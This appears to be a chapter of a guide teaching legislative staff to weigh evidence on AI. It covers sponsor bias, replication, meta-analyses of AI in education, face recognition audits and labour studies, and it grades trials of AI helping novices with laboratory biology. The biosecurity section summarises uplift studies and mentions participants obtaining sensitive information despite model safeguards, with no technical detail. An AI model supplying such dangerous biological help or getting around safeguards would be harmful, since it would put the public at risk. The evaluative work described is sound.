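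In January 2026 Utah let an AI system from Doctronic, a start-up that offers AI medical consultations, renew certain prescriptions without a doctor deciding each one. Politico reported that the company had given the state data from 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's own staff had run the study, with a language model doing part of the judging, and posted it as a preprint in 2025. In the same cases the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's only 81% of the time. Many of the treatment plans must have suited more than one illness, or the test for agreement must have been loose, for the plans to match so much more often than the diagnoses.

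The study also tested the AI on tasks like working out why a stranger has a sore throat, whereas Utah allowed it to decide whether patients should stay on drugs they already take, such as a blood-pressure pill. And 500 cases are too few to rule out rare, serious mistakes. The researchers found no case in which the AI invented clinical facts, but zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170. Utah's pilot could supply better evidence, since the state required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. How useful the reviews are depends on whether someone other than Doctronic analyses and publishes them.

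Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has as large a stake in its results as Epic or Doctronic. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has to report its crashes to the US road-safety regulator, which publishes the reports, so outsiders can check the crash count.

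Estimating the human crash rate takes more judgement than estimating Waymo's. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about roughly a third of crashes with injuries, and Waymo's researchers raised the human rate to allow for this. Lowering that rate by a third would shrink a 92% reduction to about 88%, so the adjustment explains little of the result. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with claims against human drivers, and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on that analysis, so it isn't fully independent, but it has a financial reason not to underestimate claims. Outsiders still rely on Waymo for the number of miles.

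### When the funder is a charity

Sponsors other than companies can also want a particular answer. The blogger who audited the biosecurity citations in the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues accused Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, of buying alarming research to support a ban on open-source AI that it already wanted. One reply was that Open Philanthropy had also funded a paper that disagreed, which the blogger hadn't mentioned. That paper argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access would do little to reduce it. It argued that efforts to make a pathogen spread are limited by the difficulty of collecting real-world data, that efforts to disperse one are limited by logistics, and that AI changes neither.

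That reply rebuts the strongest version of the charge, that the money buys only one conclusion, but not a weaker version. A foundation that believes a danger is serious will tend to fund people who also believe it, which is the same selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe in companies. Neither one dissenting paper nor a handful of alarming ones can show what the rest of the funded papers concluded. Someone would have to list every paper the funder had supported on the subject and compare their conclusions with those of papers that had other funders, as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs.

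A foundation earns no revenue from an alarming result, but its staff may have built a programme on the premise that the danger is real, and researchers who hope for another grant will know that. An aide should ask a foundation-funded author, just as they would an author funded by Safe Security, whether the funder chose the question, saw a draft, or could have stopped publication. The same questions apply to the think tank that put the cost of the EU's AI Act at €31 billion.

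### A reason to check

Researchers with industry funding often object that a conflict of interest doesn't show whether a finding is true, and logically they are right. The 80.83% figure was wrong because of how Siegel and colleagues counted, and it would have been just as wrong if they had no ties to Safe Security. Waymo's crash figures hold up fairly well, although Waymo's staff produced them. Toner-Rodgers's paper on materials science had no vendor behind it, and MIT ended up with no confidence in it. A witness who dismisses a study solely because a company paid for it has given the committee no evidence that the study is wrong.

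The objection is weaker when a company holds the only data, because readers can't check the results and who ran the study is one of the few things they can judge it by. Cochrane's findings also count against the objection, because sponsored trials still favoured the sponsor even though they did about as well on the usual tests of quality. A reader who has checked the design and found nothing wrong should therefore give a vendor-run trial somewhat less weight than an equally good independent one, and much less when the company has published neither its data nor the number of trials it ran.

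In a hearing, asking a witness "Who outside the company has seen the data?" is fairer and more useful than asking "Who paid you?", because it gives a witness with a sound result a way to show that it is sound.

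## Checking whether the result has been repeated

Someone outside the company who has seen the data can check whether the published numbers follow from it. Researchers usually call this reproducing a result. Replicating a result means testing it again with new data. This takes more work but catches more problems, because a fluke in the original data will still be there when someone reanalyses it. An aide with a first result needs to find out whether anyone has replicated it and, if so, how much the replication should change a committee's mind.

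### What usually happens to a first result

In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), John Ioannidis, a physician who studies research methods, examined the 49 clinical studies published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 with more than 1,000 citations. For each of the 45 that claimed a treatment worked, he looked for later studies that were at least as large and at least as well controlled.

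| What happened to the 45 claims | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Later studies contradicted the claim | 7 | 16% |
| Later studies found a smaller effect | 7 | 16% |
| Later studies found much the same effect | 20 | 44% |
| Nobody ran a comparable study | 11 | 24% |

Of the 34 claims that were retested, 20 (59%) held up. Later research contradicted or found a smaller effect for five of the six claims from non-randomised studies, compared with nine of the 39 from randomised trials. Among the randomised trials, the smaller ones fared worse. One contradicted claim, that hormone therapy after menopause protects the heart, came from a study that followed a large group of nurses. Large randomised trials later found no such protection.

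Ioannidis compared the 49 highly cited studies with less-cited ones from the same journals and found no significant difference in how often later work refuted the two groups' findings.

These percentages come from research on drugs and vitamins in the 1990s, so they don't carry over to AI. In particular, an AI tool may change between trials, unlike a drug, so a different result may mean that the first study was wrong or that the tool has improved. METR's repeated trial of coding tools had this problem in addition to its missing developers.

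### The chance that a significant finding is true

In another 2005 paper, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis set out the arithmetic behind these disappointments. In its simplest form:

chance that a significant finding is true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

The prior is the share of ideas tested in a field that are true. Power is the chance that a study will detect a true effect. The 0.05 is the share of false ideas that pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

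Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. At 17% power, which the small study of a time-saving AI tool had in the earlier example, the studies detect 34 of the true ideas. Another 40 false ideas produce significant results by chance, so 34 of the 74 significant findings, or 46%, are true. At 80% power, the studies detect 160 true ideas and still produce 40 false positives, so 80% of the significant findings are true.

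Nobody knows the real prior for claims about AI, so these figures are illustrations. The formula also assumes that each team runs one test and reports it. Suppose instead that researchers turn a fifth of their null results into positive ones, for example by trying other outcomes until one works. At 80% power they would then report 168 true findings and 192 false ones. The chance that a positive finding is true would fall to 47%, so a large study with a flexible analysis can be about as unreliable as the tiny studies.

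Statisticians have disputed how often significant results are false in practice. In 2014, Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek used the p-values in the abstracts of leading medical journals to estimate that only about 14% of the significant results were false. Ioannidis was among those who objected to their method. The formula is sound either way, because the dispute is about which values to put into it.

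It is also useful for deciding how much a second study should count. Start from the 46% above and suppose someone runs an independent repeat:

| Power of the repeat | Chance the claim is true if the repeat is significant | Chance if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 74% | 43% |
| 80% | 93% | 15% |

A small repeat study that finds nothing lowers the chance that the effect is real only slightly, from 46% to 43%. Witnesses often say that "a follow-up study failed to find the effect". Before giving that any weight, an aide should check whether the follow-up was big enough to find it.

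### Thirty-nine reviews of AI in education

In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, a column for The Hechinger Report, Barshay (2026) counted 39 meta-analyses on whether AI helps students learn, all of which reported substantial benefits. Meta-analyses of a young field probably share many of their underlying studies, so these amount to far fewer than 39 separate replications.

Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 papers in a preprint called *Presumed Effective* (2026). They had appeared in journals from Springer Nature, Wiley, SAGE and Taylor & Francis, and together had more than 3,000 citations and were gaining about 200 more each month. O'Neill found impossible statistics and nonexistent references. He said he could have caught some of the errors from the abstracts alone.

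The comparisons were often unfair too. In one of the pooled studies, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all. Another measured how anxious students said they felt after chatting with a bot, rather than their learning. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, thinks the question is too broad. She compares it to asking whether maths education works, which depends on how someone teaches it.

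O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. Journals that invite positive findings will mostly receive them, and a meta-analysis that pools the published studies will turn them into an average that looks precise.

The paper that did most to spread the claim was Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan's meta-analysis of 51 ChatGPT studies, published in a Nature Portfolio journal on 6 May 2025. They estimated that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with ChatGPT would outscore about 81% of students without it. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), Wang and Fan suggested that governments "introduce policies to promote the integration of ChatGPT into education". Readers opened the paper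 492,000 times. In 33 of the 51 studies, fewer than 35 students had used ChatGPT.

Six days after Wang and Fan's paper was published, another team posted a reanalysis of the same data that pointed to substantial publication bias, but it got a fraction of the attention, as Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLAMA LIMA*. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* lists data that Wang and Fan extracted wrongly from the original studies and calls on the editors to consider retraction. The critics had written to Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving anything. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, nearly a year after publishing it. According to the *Retraction Note*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic raised the concerns, and Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction.

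Estimates of the effect still vary when researchers pool the evidence more carefully. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and corrected for publication bias, which cut the average effect to about a third of its uncorrected size. Strohmaier and colleagues found a much larger effect for generative AI in mathematics. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found a small effect that could easily be zero. O'Neill has started his own meta-analysis, and according to The Hechinger Report, his preliminary result for 44 well-designed experiments is an average effect of roughly zero.

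| Who pooled the studies | What they pooled | Average effect, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 studies of ChatGPT | 0.87 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 37 studies of mathematics | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.72) |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 results in all subjects, corrected for publication bias | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* | 11 results in programming | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47) |
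| O'Neill (preliminary) | 44 experiments | About 0 |

The averages leave out most of what a school would want to know. Bartoš and colleagues calculated that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9 standard deviations, which spans large harm to large benefit. Strohmaier and colleagues found larger effects where AI supplemented a teacher than where it replaced one. The difference may reflect good teaching, or it may come partly from the extra hours of practice that a supplement gives students.

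Results also depend a good deal on whether students can use the AI during the test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares only randomised studies that tested students without it. In one of these, with 275 students, the groups given an AI tutor or ChatGPT both scored higher on the exercise than the group without AI, which would have looked like a success if the study had ended there. On a supervised test afterwards, neither had learned more than the group without AI.

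O'Neill's audit is itself a preliminary study by one person, who chose which 14 papers to examine, but other evidence supports it. *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, an NEPC blog post by Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh, summarizes separate work by Alyssa Lawson and colleagues, who went through the studies behind two of the meta-analyses and found that most had not properly matched the groups they compared. The retraction also supports the audit. The audit shows that the evidence for large gains is bad, not that AI doesn't help. Susanna Loeb's team at Stanford had collected almost 900 studies and judged only 20 good enough for its evidence summary, and she thinks it is too early for a meta-analysis that would be useful to schools.

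I would trust the mathematics review more than most of the 39, mainly because Strohmaier and colleagues repeat the search every two months and publish a new version with a list of what changed. In the November 2026 version they removed a study after learning that it had reused another group's data without disclosing it, and the average effect dropped from 0.57 to 0.52. The review is still a preprint. When they allowed for possible publication bias, the estimate stayed at about 0.50, but the interval widened until it reached zero.

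### Face recognition: a first result that held

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face is male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Among the three companies' products, the highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

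An industry lobbyist could reasonably have objected that the Gender Shades sample was small, that its photographs were all of politicians, and that it tested how well software guesses a person's sex, whereas police use the technology to recognise who someone is. When Buolamwini testified to a House committee in May 2019, the main evidence on recognition had yet to appear.

That December, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests face recognition software, tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8 million people, taken from police, visa and border files. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms produced false positives, wrongly deciding that both showed the same person, 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The differences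 were far smaller for false negatives, where the software misses a true match. The best algorithms showed little difference between groups, and several from Asian developers did no worse on Asian faces.

So the broad claim held when people with no stake in the first result tested different software with different faces and a different task, which is stronger support than an exact repeat would have been. The specific number changed because the companies updated their software. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the same three companies in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. A witness who gave 34.7% as the current figure in 2020 would have been citing an accurate but outdated finding.

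Legislators used this evidence in different ways. Washington State's 2020 law on government use of face recognition required vendors to let independent testers check for unfair differences in accuracy between groups, including by skin tone. Virginia's 2022 law names the NIST tests and requires police software to score at least 98% on true positives, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The 98% threshold is an odd choice because it limits false negatives, where NIST had found small differences, while a wrongful arrest starts with a false positive. The requirement on variation between groups may cover false positives, depending on which error the state looks at.

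### Five cars: a first result that shrank

In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, one of the first attempts to estimate the carbon emissions from training language models. Their largest figure was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times what an average American car emits over its lifetime, including fuel.

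The 284 tonnes came from an unusual case, Google's automated search for a better model design, which involved training a great many candidate models. By the same paper's estimate, training one large model of that general type, without the search, emitted 192 pounds. *MIT Technology Review* nevertheless ran the headline "Training a single AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes". The headline overstated the paper's figure for a single model by a factor of about 3,000.

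The figure for the search was also wrong. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the true emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-sized models, but it used much smaller ones, which made their estimate about 19 times too high. They had also assumed average hardware and an average American data centre. Google's were more efficient, which accounted for a further factor of nearly five.

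Google had an interest in a lower estimate, and only Google knew how much energy its machines had used. But the larger of the two corrections concerns how the search worked, and outsiders can check much of that against the original research paper. Strubell and colleagues had done what they could with public information. Companies can avoid this kind of delay, which was two years here, by publishing their energy use alongside the model.

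The underlying worry was still reasonable after the correction. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had emitted about 552 tonnes, almost twice the discredited figure. Anyone who had concluded in 2021 that AI's carbon emissions were a myth would have been as mistaken as someone still quoting the five-cars figure.

### Young workers: a result in dispute

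In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to other workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

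The 13% is a relative figure that measures the gap that opened up between groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Comparing different jobs within the same firm controls for shocks that hit a whole company, but it can't rule out a cause that hits junior programmers harder than their colleagues. Software openings began to fall in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, as interest rates rose and technology companies regretted hiring so many people during the pandemic.

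Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini reached a similar result with different data in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). Using CVs and job adverts covering 285,000 American firms, they found that junior employment fell at firms that had adopted generative AI compared with firms that hadn't, because the adopters hired fewer juniors rather than sacking more. But firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affected junior employment.

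By contrast, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US economy was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. Their confidence intervals ruled out changes larger than 1% (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025).

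These studies conflict less than the headlines about them did. A sharp fall in hiring among 22-year-olds in a few occupations would barely change the national mix of jobs, and an average across all Danish workers could hide it. In March 2026 two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, reported results consistent with both sets of findings. Unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, but people aged 22 to 25 were finding jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than before. The hiring result was only just statistically significant, and Anthropic sells the technology being studied.

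Several datasets therefore support the finding that young people's employment in these occupations has declined. The cause is still disputed, and a legislator would be acting on the cause. A witness who says "AI has cut entry-level jobs by 13%" presents AI as the established cause without telling the committee about the dispute.

### When nobody can check

Sometimes a result can't even be reproduced. In April 2026 Sarah Baldeo, who runs an AI company, published a paper in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, an American Psychological Association journal, on how using generative AI affects people's confidence in their work. It was based on a survey of 1,923 adults recruited online. The association issued a press release, and *TIME* and *Futurism* covered the findings. By mid-September the journal had retracted the paper because Baldeo, its only author, refused to share the data with the editors,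 according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026).

Other researchers could run a similar survey and might get the same answer, but until they do, the paper is not evidence for or against its claim. The editors asked for the data only after the paper had passed peer review, been promoted in a press release and appeared in the news. An aide can ask earlier to see the data or to have an independent statistician see it.

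### How to search

Searching for the title of the original paper is the natural start, but it misses a lot. Someone who searched only for "Gender Shades" could easily have missed the NIST report, which tested a different task under a different name. It works better to search for the claim itself and then do the following:

- Open the list of papers that cite the original in Google Scholar, and search within it for words such as "replication", "reanalysis", "comment" and "erratum".
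- Sort by date. The reanalysis of Wang and Fan's data was six days younger than the paper and had very few citations, so a list in order of popularity would have buried it.
- Look up the paper in the Retraction Watch database, and on PubPeer, where scientists post criticisms of published work.
- Read the section on related work in the newest paper on the subject. Its authors usually know which results have failed.
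- Search trial registries, such as the one run by the American Economic Association, for studies that are under way or that somebody finished and never published.

The next step is to email one person who has criticised the work and one who hasn't. This takes ten minutes, and people in a field often know about failed replications that no one has written up.

An aide who finds a second study still has to check that it is independent of the first and that it measured the same thing. Some of the later trials of novices doing biology, for example, measured something different from the original study.

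### When there is no replication

A quarter of the famous medical claims Ioannidis examined never got a proper retest, and most AI claims are much younger than those were, so a search for replications will normally find none. How to interpret that depends on how long other researchers have had to repeat the study and how hard it would be to repeat. No replication after three months means nothing. No replication after three years is a reason for some suspicion if the study has hundreds of citations and a method that any university could copy, because publication bias hides failed attempts. If the tool or the data belong to one company, nobody else could have tried, so the lack of a replication is uninformative.

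Until a result is repeated, an aide should trust its direction more than its size, and expect the size to shrink. A briefing can note the lack of a repeat in one sentence, such as "One study of 16 developers found this in early 2025, and we found no independent repeat as of December 2026." The sentence should include the date because somebody may publish a repeat soon afterward.

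## Grading the whole body of evidence, as medicine does

An aide who checks each study on a question often finds several imperfect results that disagree. Doctors have the same problem, and in 2000 some of them began developing a common method for handling it, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than a hundred organisations now use it, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane.

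People who use GRADE rate the certainty of evidence across all the studies of an outcome, meaning how sure we can be that the true effect is close to the estimate. They rate each outcome separately, because there may be good evidence of a drug's effect on blood pressure but poor evidence of its effect on deaths.

Whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology is a good question for practising this kind of grading. Legislators have been asking it since 2023, only a few public studies exist, and people have read too much into them in both directions.

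### The five steps

1. Write the question in four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes. Choose the outcomes before looking at the results, and mark the ones that are critical to the decision.
2. Collect every study of each outcome. Randomised trials start at high certainty. Observational studies, in which the researchers did not decide who got the intervention, start at low.
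3. Consider five reasons to rate down. A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one costs two.
4. Consider three reasons to rate up, which mostly apply to observational studies.
5. Give each outcome one of four ratings, and put the results and the reasons in a summary table.

| Reason to rate down | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how the researchers ran the studies could have distorted the results |
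| Inconsistency | The results differ more than chance would explain, and nobody knows why |
| Indirectness | The people, the tool, the comparison or the outcome differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval includes effects that would lead to different decisions |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished |

The evidence on smoking is the usual example of rating up. No trial has randomly assigned people to thirty years of smoking, so the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer starts at low. But smokers get the disease at least 15 times as often as other people, and GRADE allows rating up two levels for an effect of more than fivefold. Another reason to rate up is that the risk rises with the number of cigarettes. GRADE's only other reason for rating up applies when the known biases would have hidden an effect, yet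 the studies found one.

GRADE's developers also suggest standard wording for each rating, which is useful for anyone writing a briefing:

| Rating | What it means | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "AI helps" |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | "AI probably helps" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "AI may help" |
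| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | "We are very uncertain whether AI helps" |

### Writing the question

People who work on this subject usually ask whether AI gives novices "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids that as its main term, because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. Writing out the four parts solves this:

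- Population: adults with little or no laboratory experience.
- Intervention: general AI chatbots as well as the internet.
- Comparison: the internet alone.
- Outcomes: finishing a series of laboratory tasks (critical), succeeding at a single task, answering biology questions correctly on a computer, and making and using a harmful agent (critical).

Some biosecurity researchers think novices are the wrong people to study, because people with some training will get useful help from AI sooner than novices will, and past attackers such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees. Others reply that there are far more novices. Either way, a rating of the evidence on novices doesn't apply to people with biology degrees.

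The question also needs a date, because the best evidence is about AI from mid-2025, while a legislator in December 2026 wants to know about current AI. It makes sense to rate the evidence for each period.

An informal literature search in 2026 found 11 trials that compared people working on biology problems with and without AI. Only two took place in a laboratory, and both studied novices. Most of the others, including the RAND and OpenAI studies, scored written plans or answers. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory work with newer AI.

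### The main laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, describes a randomized trial for which the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to work with the internet and AI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. After four hours of training in using AI, both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in how to do the work.

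The participants attempted five tasks that model part of the process of making a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was finishing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
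| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Anyone with a calculator can check the first row. The ratio is 4/77 divided by 5/76, or 0.79. The usual approximate interval is

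0.79 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76))

which runs from 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method that works better for small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. Nearly all the width comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5, the numbers of people who finished. The trial had 153 participants, but on its main outcome it is about as informative as nine finishers can make it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the AI group would have been ahead.

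The researchers reported P = 0.759 for this outcome, using a one-sided test for a benefit from AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. This does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI doesn't help.

The trial was also less sensitive than planned. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who had thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or do nothing should lower their belief in the doubling from 50% to about 40% after learning that the trial found no significant difference. If they had been considering a tripling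 instead of a doubling, their belief in it should fall to about 22%. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

Other results favoured AI somewhat. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task against 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. A witness could quote those figures accurately and still mislead a committee, because they are the best result among several, the researchers did not adjust for having tested several outcomes, and the figures leave out people who dropped out.

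The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 steps in the preprint, or 16 of 17 in Active Site's summary of the trial. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reached a late step in a task had already passed the earlier ones. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

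Between the second and eighth week, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the AI of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures. Even this wording goes a little too far for the main outcome, because the interval includes a completion rate 2.6 times as high with AI. "AI did not help" goes much further, and overstates the trial's result about as badly as "AI makes it easy" overstated the result of the 2023 classroom exercise.

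### Two smaller studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. All ten attempted a harmless three-day procedure and could try again if they failed.

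After two attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT had completed the steps, compared with three of the five without it. When the researchers tested the samples, they confirmed that the procedure had worked for three people with ChatGPT and two without. By either count, the difference is one person. The ratio of confirmed success rates is 1.5, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 5.5. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which could have hidden a difference.

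Romero-Severson and colleagues did not claim a statistically significant effect, and they argue that studies like theirs should describe in detail how people use AI instead of testing for one. They reported, for example, that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. An observation like this doesn't fit well in a GRADE table, but a company designing safeguards might learn more from it than from the ratio.

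They also recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any help will be visible. The Active Site trial shows the risk in that advice, because almost nobody could complete its core tasks with AI either.

The computer-based study has the most striking result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Christina Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to several AI models did better on seven of the eight sets. According to the abstract, they were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

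The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The effect is still large, and even the low end of the interval is far from zero.

The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without scientific backgrounds appear to have answered the questions in six of the eight sets, and the researchers alternated each of them between having AI and not having it rather than assigning them at random. The other 47 did the coding problems, with random assignment. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had much longer. AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them.

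The abstract also says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The body of the paper says only that they gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker claim, since some may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

### Rating the evidence

For the critical outcome, finishing the core laboratory tasks, the evidence starts at high because it comes from randomised trials.

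There is little reason to rate it down for risk of bias. The judges did not know which group each sample came from, and the analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not finishing. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended and changed the statistical test they had registered, but they did both before learning who was in which group. Participants knew which group they were in, which is unavoidable in a trial like this.

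One of the study's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI companies and had a representative on the advisory board. Staff at several AI companies also helped with the design and operations. These companies would presumably welcome evidence that their products give little dangerous help. Most raters would probably still leave the rating unchanged, because the funders had no authority over the design and the researchers published their analysis code.

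Inconsistency is not a problem either. The pilot leaned towards AI and the main trial leaned slightly the other way, but the pilot's interval is so wide that the two results are compatible.

Imprecision lowers the rating by two levels. GRADE's developers suggest, as a rule of thumb, rating down when fewer than about 300 people across all the studies had the outcome. Here only nine did, and the interval includes both a large fall and a large rise.

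Publication bias is hard to judge. Active Site registered its trial and published a result that surprised many experts, which is reassuring. Less is public about the trials AI companies run themselves. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and that Anthropic reported notable uplift in its own tests of novices working on how to acquire biological weapons. Those tests did not involve laboratory work, so they don't change this rating.

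For a question about mid-2025 AI, indirectness is a modest concern. The participants had equipment and materials that a lone amateur would have to obtain, which made the tasks easier than in real life. They could not email anyone or post questions on forums, which made the tasks harder. The AI models had no safety filters, so they would refuse less than the public versions. These differences have opposing effects and may not justify a lower rating.

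When the evidence is applied to the AI of late 2026, indirectness lowers its rating by at least another level. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND to re-examine the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list before doing any work by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

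So some of the failures that looked like clumsiness were probably caused by wrong advice from the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible, though their reanalysis can't show how much. The 29 people who got that far may have been the most capable, and the others might not have succeeded as often even with the right advice.

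This is the summary table for the whole question. The numbers are people, or answers in the third row, per 1,000.

| Outcome | Evidence | Internet only | Internet and AI (95% interval) | Certainty for mid-2025 AI | Certainty for late-2026 AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the core laboratory tasks (critical) | 1 trial, 153 people | 66 | 52 (16 to 173) | Low | Very low |
| Growing cells successfully | Same trial | 553 | 689 (537 to 895) | Moderate | Low |
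| Answering biology questions correctly | 1 study, 57 people | About 50 | About 170 (120 to 270) | Low | Very low |
| Making and using a harmful agent (critical) | None | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence | No evidence |

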